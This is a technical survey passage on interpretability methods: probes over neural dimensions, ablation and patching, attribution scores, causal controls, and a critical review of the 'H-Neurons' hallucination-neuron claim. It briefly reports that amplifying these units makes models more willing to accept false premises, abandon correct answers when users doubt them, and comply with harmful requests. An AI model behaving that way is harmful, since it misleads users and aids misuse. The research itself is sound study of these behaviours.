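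Transfer is evidence that a probe has learned something general about the property, while overlap concerns which dimensions it learned from. A researcher can relate the two by retraining a probe on the second dataset using only the dimensions selected on the first. If this probe is as accurate as one trained on the dimensions selected on the second dataset, and clearly more accurate than probes trained on random sets of the same size, the two selected sets are interchangeable, and neither is the only set that encodes the property.

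## Changing the selected dimensions and watching the model

Researchers test whether a network uses the dimensions a probe relies on by changing the values of those dimensions while the network runs and measuring the effect on its output. The result depends on which values they put in, what they measure and what they compare it with.

### Four kinds of change

Four interventions are common. *Zeroing* sets the chosen dimensions to zero. *Mean replacement* sets each one to its average over a dataset. *Patching* replaces their values with those from a run on another input, such as the same sentence in a different tense. *Shifting* moves the values towards another class by adding a multiple of the difference between the class means.

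Zero has no special meaning for most dimensions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls it arbitrary and prefers replacing activations with their mean or with activations from other inputs, which keeps the model closer to its usual range. These methods remove only information that varies across the dataset. For example, if every sentence contains a verb, using the mean can remove the verb's tense but not the fact that there is a verb.

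Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the property, let m be the midpoint between a unit's values on them, and let Δ be the other input's value minus the original one. Setting the unit to v then has a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the inputs, and −1 gives the unit its value on the other input. Suppose a dimension is 6 for a past-tense verb and 4 for the same verb in the present tense, and these are also the class averages.

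| Intervention on the past-tense verb | New value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean replacement | 5 | 0 |
| Patching from the present-tense verb | 4 | −1 |
| Zeroing | 0 | −5 |
| Shifting by eight times the difference of means | −10 | −15 |

Zeroing this dimension moves it far beyond any normal present-tense value. If the two values were 1 and −1 instead, zeroing would have a dose of 0. So zeroing fifty dimensions at once may affect some much more strongly than others.

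*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing was significantly less damaging than mean replacement in image networks. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a method that optimises the replacement constant instead of fixing it in advance.

Removing information from the selected dimensions tests necessity. If the output gets worse, the model needed something in those dimensions. To test sufficiency, researchers can either patch their values into an input with the opposite property and see whether the output switches, or keep only the chosen units and remove the rest.

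### Values that never occur

Changing some dimensions and not others can create combinations of values that the network never produces. Suppose two dimensions are near-copies, both high for past-tense verbs and low for present-tense ones. If we take a past-tense verb and replace only the first dimension's value with its value from a present-tense verb, the first will be low while the second stays high. The later layers then receive a vector unlike any they received in training.

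*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patches of single coordinates will eventually produce a vector outside the natural range, unless the natural vectors fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Suppose, for example, that the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

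Some of these deviations are harmless, because the next layer's weights cancel them. Others can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. For example, a later unit might activate only when our dimension falls below −5, which never happens with real text. Shifting the dimension to −10 would activate that unit, and the output might change to the present tense even though the model doesn't normally use the dimension for tense. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a disagreement about a related problem, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway and Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice.

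### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy causes the opposite error, because a model may use a unit and still do well without it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six feedforward units, in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that promote words starting with a vowel after the word "an". Zeroing these units gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means the next-word probabilities stayed the same and larger values mean they changed more. Zeroing nearly all the other units in those six feedforward blocks, 86,006 of 86,016, gave 0.053.

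The group is therefore necessary, and sufficient within those layers, but no single unit in it is necessary. Shilov and colleagues removed the units one at a time, with the other feedforward units in those layers already silenced. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever unit they removed, compared with 4.56 when they removed all six. This held even for a unit in layer 14 that accounted for most of the group's effect when it was the only one left. A test that deletes one unit at a time would therefore have missed all six. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

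Later layers can also seem to compensate for a deletion, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair, describes patching in values from randomly chosen inputs as probably the most principled way to delete information, because those values occur naturally. But even this kind of deletion can understate a unit's importance if later layers compensate for it.

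Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from units that oppose the signal all along. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, changed the dose in the most important units, and measured how much other units then contributed to the correct verdict. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution of most units fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

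A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it pushes harder against the verdict when the signal is stronger. Of the 81 units and directions tested downstream of the important units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the correct answer's score and counterweights subtract 3 in response. Deleting the unit also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 7.

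### Removing units from a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings on the translation models themselves as well as on probes. They zeroed units in order of rank and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Their cross-model ranking favours units with a close counterpart in another network. Zeroing the top 50 of 2,000 hidden-state dimensions in this ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Zeroing dimensions in order of variance lowered BLEU less than using the cross-model ranking, so high variance alone does not explain the effect.

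Changing the units ranked highest for parts of speech or semantic labels also damaged translation less than changing those ranked highest across models, but more than changing those ranked lowest across models. We would expect this if translation depends on much more than parts of speech. But a fall in BLEU can't confirm that a dimension encodes parts of speech, because losing the meaning of a noun or the order of the words would also lower the score. To test a claim about a particular property, researchers have to measure that property in the output.

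### The second pitfall: encoded is not the same as used

Antverg and Belinkov designed such a test for multilingual BERT, XLM-R and three single-language models. The second pitfall they describe is assuming that a network uses whatever a probe can read from it. To check whether it does, they change the top n dimensions of a ranking for every word that has the property, run the remaining layers, and look at the words the model predicts.

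To move a word from value z to value z′, such as from feminine to masculine, they shift each selected dimension d:

h_d ← h_d + α_d (q(z′)_d − q(z)_d)

Here q(z) is the average vector for words with value z. The multiplier α_d falls from β for the top-ranked dimension to zero for the lowest-ranked of all 768. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 on development data. Low values changed few words in the intended way, and high values caused more unrelated errors, so they chose β = 8.

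The main measure is "correct lemma, wrong value", the share of all predictions that keep the word's dictionary form but change the property, for example by changing "sleeps" to "slept". The overall error rate counts every changed word. A large gap between the two means the intervention also disturbed other information.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions with the largest differences of means gave a 49% error rate and 37% on "correct lemma, wrong value", so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same dimensions gave a 1% error rate and 0% on "correct lemma, wrong value".

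Zeroing was ineffective more generally. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. After they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. Sometimes zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions first worked better than starting with the highest-ranked.

One likely reason is that the model could see every input word and only had to reproduce it, so it had plenty of redundant information. For the same reason, the shifting results are evidence that the later layers read gender from the changed dimensions when reproducing a word, but not that the model uses those dimensions to choose the gender of a missing word from context.

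The researchers tested eight combinations of language and property in three layers, which makes 24 settings for each group of models. The table counts how often each ranking had the highest "correct lemma, wrong value" score at the point where adding dimensions stopped helping.

| Model | Probe coefficients | Gaussian | Difference of means | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 5 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
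| XLM-R | 8 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 7 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

The Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy for small sets of dimensions, but it is almost never the best when the selected dimensions are changed. This is good evidence that a ranking that is excellent for prediction can be poor at finding the dimensions the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that Probeless, the difference-of-means ranking, tends to select used dimensions more than the other two rankings do. That conclusion is harder to establish, because the intervention itself depends on differences of means.

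### Does the test favour its own ranking?

Probeless sorts dimensions by the size of δ_d, the difference of means on dimension d, and the test shifts each selected dimension by α_d δ_d. For a property with two values, Probeless therefore selects the dimensions that the test moves furthest and gives the largest multipliers α_d to the largest differences, so no other ranking can move the vector further with the same number of dimensions.

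To see why this matters, let g_d be the amount by which the output changes when dimension d rises by one unit. If the response is roughly linear, the total effect is

change in output ≈ Σ α_d δ_d g_d

Suppose dimension A has a difference of means of 2 and a sensitivity g of 0.5, while B has a difference of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 3. With a multiplier of 8, shifting A changes the output by 8 and shifting B changes it by 4.8. If we moved both by one unit instead, B's effect would be six times as large as A's.

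The test can still be a reasonable measure of use. In normal operation, A accounts for more of the difference between the classes than B does (2 × 0.5 = 1.0, compared with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6), so in one sense the model uses A more. But this reasoning works best for shifts of about the natural size. With a multiplier of 8, a word that starts at its class average ends up at a dose of −15, where the response may no longer be linear. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses in their models levelled off beyond −1.

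The results are mixed on how much this advantage matters. In multilingual BERT, Probeless had a significantly higher overall error rate than the other rankings, as we would expect if it moved the vectors further. The reversed Probeless ranking did not affect the output, but this is weak evidence because the test barely moves its dimensions. But large movements alone would not explain why so many changed words kept their dictionary form. For English tense, the ranking by the probe's coefficients beat Probeless in all three layers of all three models, despite lacking this advantage.

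This objection is an inference from the two formulas and appears to have no published reply. A fairer comparison would scale each ranking's shift to the same total length, or patch in values from real words of the other class. If Probeless still performed better, the conclusion would be much stronger.

Some independent evidence supports looking at class differences. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their most important feedforward units because true and false statements separated most sharply there. Giving these one or two units their values from the opposite statement reduced the margin in favour of the correct verdict by 53% to 57%. This swap reverses the signal instead of removing it, so if the margin changes linearly, removal would reduce it by only about half as much, which is still a lot for one or two units.

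### Whose output changes?

Some recent intervention studies measure a probe's output rather than the model's. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* patches the values of the 53 to 92 dimensions selected by an L1 probe from AI-written texts into human-written ones. Depending on the text generator, this changed the probe's prediction from "human" to "AI" for 1.1% to 8.2% of the texts, 10 to 16 times as often as patching random sets of the same size. Patching in the other direction changed the prediction for 0.7% to 5.7%. Replacing the selected dimensions with their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

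The paper concludes that the signal is easy to inject and hard to erase. Part of this asymmetry arises because, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, mean replacement moves the average text only half as far as patching does.

A bigger problem is that the predictions come from a second probe, which reads all 9,216 stored values, and the patched values never pass through BERT's remaining layers. The second probe is linear, so patching changes its score by the sum of w_d times the change in each dimension. The researchers could have calculated this from the coefficients without an experiment. Dimensions that one probe selects will usually matter to another probe trained on the same labels, so an advantage over random sets is unsurprising. The experiment shows which dimensions the second probe relies on, but not whether BERT itself uses them.

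Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measured both outputs. They replaced the feedforward blocks of two small models with transcoders, learned networks that approximate a block's output using a few active features at a time. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next word. They then removed features that appeared in only one group. The table shows the results for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B.

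| Features removed | Probe's toxicity score | Prompts where the top next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the next word | 101.8 | 100% |

Much of the information the probe uses therefore has no effect on the next word. The design exaggerates the separation, because each set excludes the features that contribute to both outputs. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases. The experiment can't show whether toxicity features affect words later in the response.

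### Scoring units by their effect on the output

Testing every unit by intervention takes a separate run for each. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. Shilov and colleagues score a feedforward unit with value h as

a = |h × ∂log p / ∂h|

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next word. The derivative measures how quickly log p changes when h changes slightly, and multiplying it by h estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero. If h is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, removing the unit should change log p by about 0.6. To estimate the effect of patching instead, researchers replace h with the difference between its values on two inputs. This is the same kind of product as δ_d g_d in the shifting test, so it combines the difference that Probeless measures with the sensitivity that Probeless ignores.

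A gradient score can therefore distinguish units that a probe cannot. Suppose two units are exact copies, but later layers use only the first. An L2 probe gives both units the same coefficient and Probeless gives them the same score, but gradient attribution gives the second unit a score of zero.

Derivatives can still be misleading when units are redundant. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both units have a value of 1. A small change in either unit has no effect, so both derivatives are zero, although removing both units would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages each unit's derivative at several points along a path from a baseline to the actual values. If both units rise together from 0 to 1, the derivatives are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each unit gets a score of 0.5.

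As a check, Shilov and colleagues tried to recover 28 feedforward units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. The 40 units with the highest gradient scores included 17 of the 28, whereas 40 random units from the layer's 14,336 would include 0.08 on average. For questions about hours, months and weekdays, the method recovered between 77% and 93% of the units in shorter reference lists. These figures measure only agreement between two methods, because the reference lists come from an analysis of the model's internal vectors and the true set of units isn't known.

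The researchers also compared several scores for ranking units. For each score, they grouped units that often ranked highly together and intervened on the groups. Groups based on activity times gradient explained at least one layer's contribution for 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for gradients alone and under 3% for activity alone. A unit's activity alone therefore appears to be a poor guide to its effect. They did not include probe coefficients, so the comparison doesn't show how well those would do.

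Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used such scores to look for circuits, sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of this preference that remains when all units outside the circuit are set to their average values. Its completeness is the share that remains when the units inside the circuit are set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

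Circuits of about 200 feedforward units came close to perfect on both measures. With a suitable attribution method, they were as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. With integrated gradients, circuits of the feedforward block's output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. This supports the view that feedforward units are better candidates for single-unit explanations than output coordinates. However, mean replacement preserves everything the test sentences have in common, so 200 units are enough to choose the verb's number but not to process the whole sentence.

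Changing a single unit can also be enough to change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Rescaling one unit in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. In one of these questions, they also changed a cluster of six units whose descriptions concerned states, but the top answer stayed the same, so a plausible description of a unit doesn't replace testing its effect by intervention.

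The main scores answer different questions.

| Score | What makes it large | Main weakness as evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | The probe relies on the dimension, given the others | The model may not read it at all |
| Difference of means | The classes have very different averages | Ignores the model's sensitivity |
| Activity or difference × gradient | The output seems to depend on the unit's value | Misses saturated and redundant units |
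| Measured effect of an intervention | The output changes when the unit does | Out-of-range values and backups |

### Controls for a causal claim

Changing any large set of units does some damage, so the first control is random units of the same number and type. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this into their measure:

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

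If normal accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 72% when random units are silenced and 40% when the circuit is silenced, necessity is 0.4. The random units should be about as active as the selected ones. Otherwise the comparison may be too easy, because silencing a unit that was already almost silent has little effect.

The second control changes units that the ranking did not select but that correlate with the property about as strongly. For a top-50 list, a researcher could choose 50 other units on which a retrained probe is equally accurate. If changing these has the same effect on the output, the ranking has found nothing specific to the selected 50. If only the selected units have an effect, the ranking has found something beyond correlation. Random units can't distinguish these cases because most of them predict the property less well.

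The third control is to measure unrelated abilities, because a unit that every task depends on will also look necessary for tense. Li and Subramani removed circuits for six tasks from five models and measured the damage to every task. When circuits were made of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, those found by one of the two attribution methods were barely task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single feedforward units were much more specific.

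However, the single-unit circuits varied greatly between inputs. Typically, the units that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. The two attribution methods also produced very different lists for the same task, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.16. An effect on the output is therefore good evidence that the model uses a particular set of units, but not that it uses only that set.

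*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same control to broader abilities in six models. Removing units selected for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact. Removing units selected for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions, but the sentences were still well formed. General damage to the models would have harmed both abilities each time.

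## One claim tested in several ways: hallucination neurons

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny set of feedforward units predicts when a language model will hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. They called these units H-Neurons and found that scaling them up or down also changes the model's behavior. In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues re-examined the claim on two models using five checks. Other researchers have repeated parts of the work. These studies provide separate evidence on whether the units detect hallucinations, whether only these units carry the signal, and whether they influence the model's behavior.

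### How the units are chosen

Gao and colleagues start from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without admitting that it doesn't know. Another model, GPT-4o, marks the words that contain the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" doesn't weaken the signal.

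An L1-regularized logistic regression then uses each unit's share of its block's output to identify the answer words of hallucinated responses. The units with positive coefficients are the H-Neurons.

The paper's formula assigns the label 1 to the answer words of correct responses, but its text assigns the label 1 to the answer words of hallucinated responses. The documentation for the researchers' code agrees with the text, so the formula is probably a misprint. But anyone who reimplemented the method from the formula would select units that are more active when the model is right.

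The same documentation recommends an L2 penalty to people who only want a detector, because it typically raises accuracy by 1% to 3%. A sparse probe is therefore nearly as accurate as one that uses every unit, though including the other units improves accuracy slightly.

### Do the units detect hallucinations?

Gao and colleagues tested their probes on new TriviaQA questions, NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). They used only one response per question, so the test included questions that a model gets right some of the time. Across six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, they found that fewer than 0.1% of the units could reliably predict hallucinations.

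They also compared the selected units with the same number of random ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the selected units detected hallucinations more accurately, by 14.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 15.0 on BioASQ and 11.0 on NQ-Open. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the selected units failed to detect hallucinations about invented entities.

Without retraining, the probes also beat guessing on all three question sets in the base versions of all six models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning had also changed the weights of the selected units relatively little. On a scale from 0 for the most changed unit to 1 for the least changed, the H-Neurons of Mistral Small averaged about 0.97. This is good evidence that the signal exists before instruction tuning, but it doesn't show that these units are special in the base models, because the probes were compared there with guessing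 and not with random units.

Cavus and colleagues repeated the detection experiment on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They labelled whole responses instead of individual words. The table shows the AUC of their Gemma probes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
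| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every probe beats guessing on every question set. Results for NQ-Open are the least stable. In a separate run, the probe trained and tested on it had an AUC of only 0.628. BioASQ is the easiest set for all three probes, even the one trained on NQ-Open. BioASQ's correct and hallucinated answers may differ in some simple way, such as length, which a probe could pick up without detecting falsehood.

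A probe with a good AUC can also fail to classify answers to new questions. The BioASQ probe tended to give hallucinated answers higher scores than correct ones on the other two sets, but its balanced accuracy there (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on correct answers) was only 50%, no better than guessing. The cut-off learned on BioASQ evidently put nearly all the new answers on one side. Choosing a better cut-off would require labelled answers from the new set.

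Cavus and colleagues compare two different quantities when they say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones. Their figure for TriviaQA, 0.311, is the AUC minus 0.5, which is the improvement over guessing. The original figure, 0.149, is the improvement in accuracy over random units, which is harder to achieve because random units carry information too.

*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a blog post by Nguyen, describes a replication on Gemma 3 4B that reached 76.5% accuracy on held-out trivia questions. If the original probe was about as accurate, it was about 26.5 points above guessing, and its 14.9-point gain over random units would put those units at roughly 62%. Cavus and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 71.2% for their probe, or 21.2 points above guessing, so it may well have been slightly worse than the original. They also attribute the original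 figures to a different model family, although the figures match the original results for Gemma 3 4B.

All three question sets contain short factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained sparse probes on more varied tasks: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Probes trained on general knowledge scored 0.86 on further general questions, but only between 0.51 and 0.63 in the other five domains.

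A loose definition of hallucination may explain some of this failure. The financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task was to decide whether a program had a security flaw. A wrong answer to either is an error, but hardly an invented fact. There is no strong reason to expect one signal for all of these errors.

However, transfer can also fail between very similar tasks. *Readable but Not Controllable* includes two sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other had an AUC of 0.76 or 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which set was used for training, but between 0.47 and 0.65 in three medical models. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that transfer also failed between the fields of a reference. They asked Qwen2.5 32B for references on computer-science topics and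 trained separate probes on the model's layer outputs to detect errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (permanent document identifiers). Each probe had an AUC of at least 0.81 on its own field, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others.

There is also some doubt about what the probes detect. Questions that a model always answers correctly are probably about well-known facts, and those it always gets wrong are probably about obscure ones, so a probe trained on these two groups could learn to recognise whether the model remembers anything relevant. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. They point out that models can hallucinate from relying on statistical shortcuts as well as from lacking knowledge. If they are right, such a detector could miss a false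 answer that the model draws from a strong but misleading association.

The claim that hallucinations can be detected from these neurons therefore holds up for short factual questions, in several models and independent replications. The evidence does not support a general hallucination detector, so a probe needs testing on each new kind of question.

### Is the signal confined to these units?

Three of the five checks by Cavus and colleagues test whether other units could have replaced the selected ones. Each requires little more than refitting the probe.

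- *Correlation.* For each selected unit, find its strongest correlation with any unselected unit. The warning sign is a correlation above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected units.
- *Stability.* Resample the training data with replacement at least five times and select units again each time. The warning sign is an average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 between the resulting lists.
- *Change of penalty.* Refit the probe with an L2 penalty and take equally many top-ranked units. The warning sign is an overlap below 50% with the L1 selection.

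The results for Gemma 3 4B triggered every warning on every question set.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Units correlated above 0.7 with an unselected unit | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity of resampled lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Overlap with L2 selection | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected units, 19 are closely correlated with at least one unit outside the list. Since an L1 penalty selects more or less arbitrarily among near-copies, Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected units are representatives of larger correlated groups.

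The correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. The best match among 348,160 unrelated units would have a correlation of about 0.2 with 500 training examples, and about 0.6 with 50. But a correlation of 0.7 leaves half of a unit's variance unexplained, so many of the correlates are not copies and some may not predict hallucinations at all. A more direct test would remove the selected units and retrain the probe on the rest, but Cavus and colleagues don't report doing this. They also don't say how many unselected units have equally close correlates, so the result may hold for feedforward units in general.

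Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, and they are especially strict for short lists. Two lists of four units that differ in a single unit share three of five distinct units, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6, so lists of this length pass only if they are identical. A similarity of 0.47 between lists of ten means that they share about six units, which is considerable agreement given 348,160 candidates. The averages are also imprecise because they come from only five resamples, and 0.69 on BioASQ is almost at the threshold.

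Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability in more models. When they retrained each probe with five random seeds, the lists of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. This is surprising because penalised logistic regression has no bad local solutions. The seed should matter only if it changes the data split, training stops early, or several sets of coefficients fit about equally well.

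A low overlap between L1 and L2 selections is even less informative about H-Neurons in particular, because most L1 selections would probably show it too. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the L2 probe overlapped little with every other method. Comparing L1 and L2 selections also partly repeats the correlation check, because an L2 penalty spreads weight over correlated units.

Another of the five checks compares lists from different datasets and models. For Gemma, the TriviaQA list shares four units with the BioASQ list and one with the NQ-Open list, while the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none. Both overlaps are far larger than expected for random lists under the hypergeometric test. The Gemma list for TriviaQA and the MedGemma list for BioASQ also share three units, although both the model and the questions differ.

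Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a partly shared mechanism with a lot of structure specific to each dataset. But some of the differences arise because the selection is unstable. Two lists from resampled TriviaQA data have a similarity of only 0.47, so the 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is more than half of what we could expect if both datasets involved the same units. The NQ-Open list has only four units, so it could not overlap much with any other list.

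Cavus and colleagues single out unit 4146 in layer 16, which is on both the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma and on the BioASQ list for MedGemma. They propose it as a target for further tests but did not silence it on its own. In his replication on the same model, Nguyen found that a different unit, 4288 in layer 20, had by far the largest coefficient. That unit dropped out of the probe when he weakened the L1 penalty, and it failed several causal tests, so a large coefficient evidently did not guarantee that the unit mattered.

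The selected units also depend on the word at which researchers measure them. *Readable but Not Controllable* ranked units separately at two positions. The two top-50 lists barely overlapped, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.004 to 0.032 depending on the model. But the top 500 units from each position arranged the examples in very similar ways, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, so the same information can apparently appear in different units a word later.

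The paper also helps explain why H-Neurons can beat random units without being the only ones that carry the signal. Its selected units were better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets caught up at around 300. The original settings select about 35 units for Gemma 3 4B, which is in the range where selection helps. Both results are compatible with a signal that many units carry weakly and a few carry somewhat more strongly.

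Chen and colleagues made the selection more stable by using stability selection with an elastic net, keeping only units that were selected in more than 60% of 20 runs. This left between 30 and 224 units with positive coefficients for each field of a reference, out of about 1.77 million. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, no unit passed. These lists are therefore much less likely to include units selected by chance than the list from a single L1 fit. But stability selection can still miss near-copies, so the units it leaves out may still be informative.

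The claim that hallucination is located in one particular set of units does not hold up. Each check is imperfect, but nearly all the evidence is against the claim, including the original paper's advice to use an L2 penalty for the best accuracy.

### Do the units change what the model does?

Gao and colleagues multiplied the values of the H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3 while the models ran. They then measured how readily the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text, abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt, or complied with harmful requests. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. Gao and colleagues infer that the units encode a tendency to give the user an answer even if it is untrue, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. They concede that simply scaling the units is not enough to control it effectively.

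Nguyen reproduced part of this result. Amplifying his 38 units raised the rate at which Gemma 3 4B followed misleading text by 6.3 percentage points, while scaling random units had no clear effect. The result changed with scaling strength on only 14% of the test items. He also found that at high strengths the model sometimes wrote out its answer instead of giving the letter of an option, which the scoring program wrongly counted as resistance to the misleading text. A blog post about one model is limited evidence, but the comparison with random units makes it a useful test.

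These experiments measure compliance, not how often a model answers ordinary questions wrongly. Cavus and colleagues measured these errors in the remaining check of their protocol, using 500 questions and five random seeds. They silenced the selected units, doubled them, or intervened on random units from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Selected units silenced | Selected units doubled | Random units |
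|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They conclude that suppressing the selected units has a significant effect that suppressing random units does not, but the table doesn't establish this. On TriviaQA, silencing the selected units lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and silencing random units lowered it by 1.4, so more than half of the drop could be general disruption. On BioASQ, silencing random units changed accuracy twice as much as silencing the selected units did, though in the opposite direction.

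Cavus and colleagues tested significance only between the silenced and unmodified models, leaving out the random units. They used McNemar's test, which compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. The p-values were below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ. A change of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500. Even if five answers changed, all in the same direction, an exact test would give p = 0.06, so the test probably pooled the five seeds. If the seeds reused some of the same questions, the observations were not independent and the p-values are too small.

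The direction of the effect is also odd. If the units caused hallucinations, silencing them should make the model more accurate, but accuracy fell in both models. Amplifying the units also lowered accuracy, which looks more like slight damage to the models than control over hallucination. Two features of the experiment could explain this without contradicting the original claim. Cavus and colleagues kept all units with non-zero coefficients, so they may have silenced some that are more active when the model is right. They also counted every refusal to answer as wrong. If silencing H-Neurons makes a model guess less often, it will answer "I don't know" more often and lose the points it would have gained from lucky guesses.

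Two larger studies found no clear effect on factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected units by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, with 200 held-out questions in each of six domains. Silencing the units changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), and tripling them changed it by even less. *Readable but Not Controllable* intervened on one layer at a time in four models, each with four sets of medical questions. Intervening on selected units changed the output by 0.0042 more than intervening on random ones, on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction. Some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed a real effect, but those with more statistical power also showed no advantage for the selected units.

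The evidence therefore supports only a narrow causal claim, that scaling H-Neurons can make a model more compliant. This evidence includes an independent test with random controls in Gemma 3 4B. There is no good evidence that silencing H-Neurons makes a model more truthful. Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these results.

The most favourable evidence that factual errors can be controlled comes from made-up references. For each field, Chen and colleagues silenced the selected units or multiplied them by four, then checked whether the model got that field right. The table shows the percentage of correct entries.

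| Field | Unmodified | Field's units silenced | Random units silenced | Field's units × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

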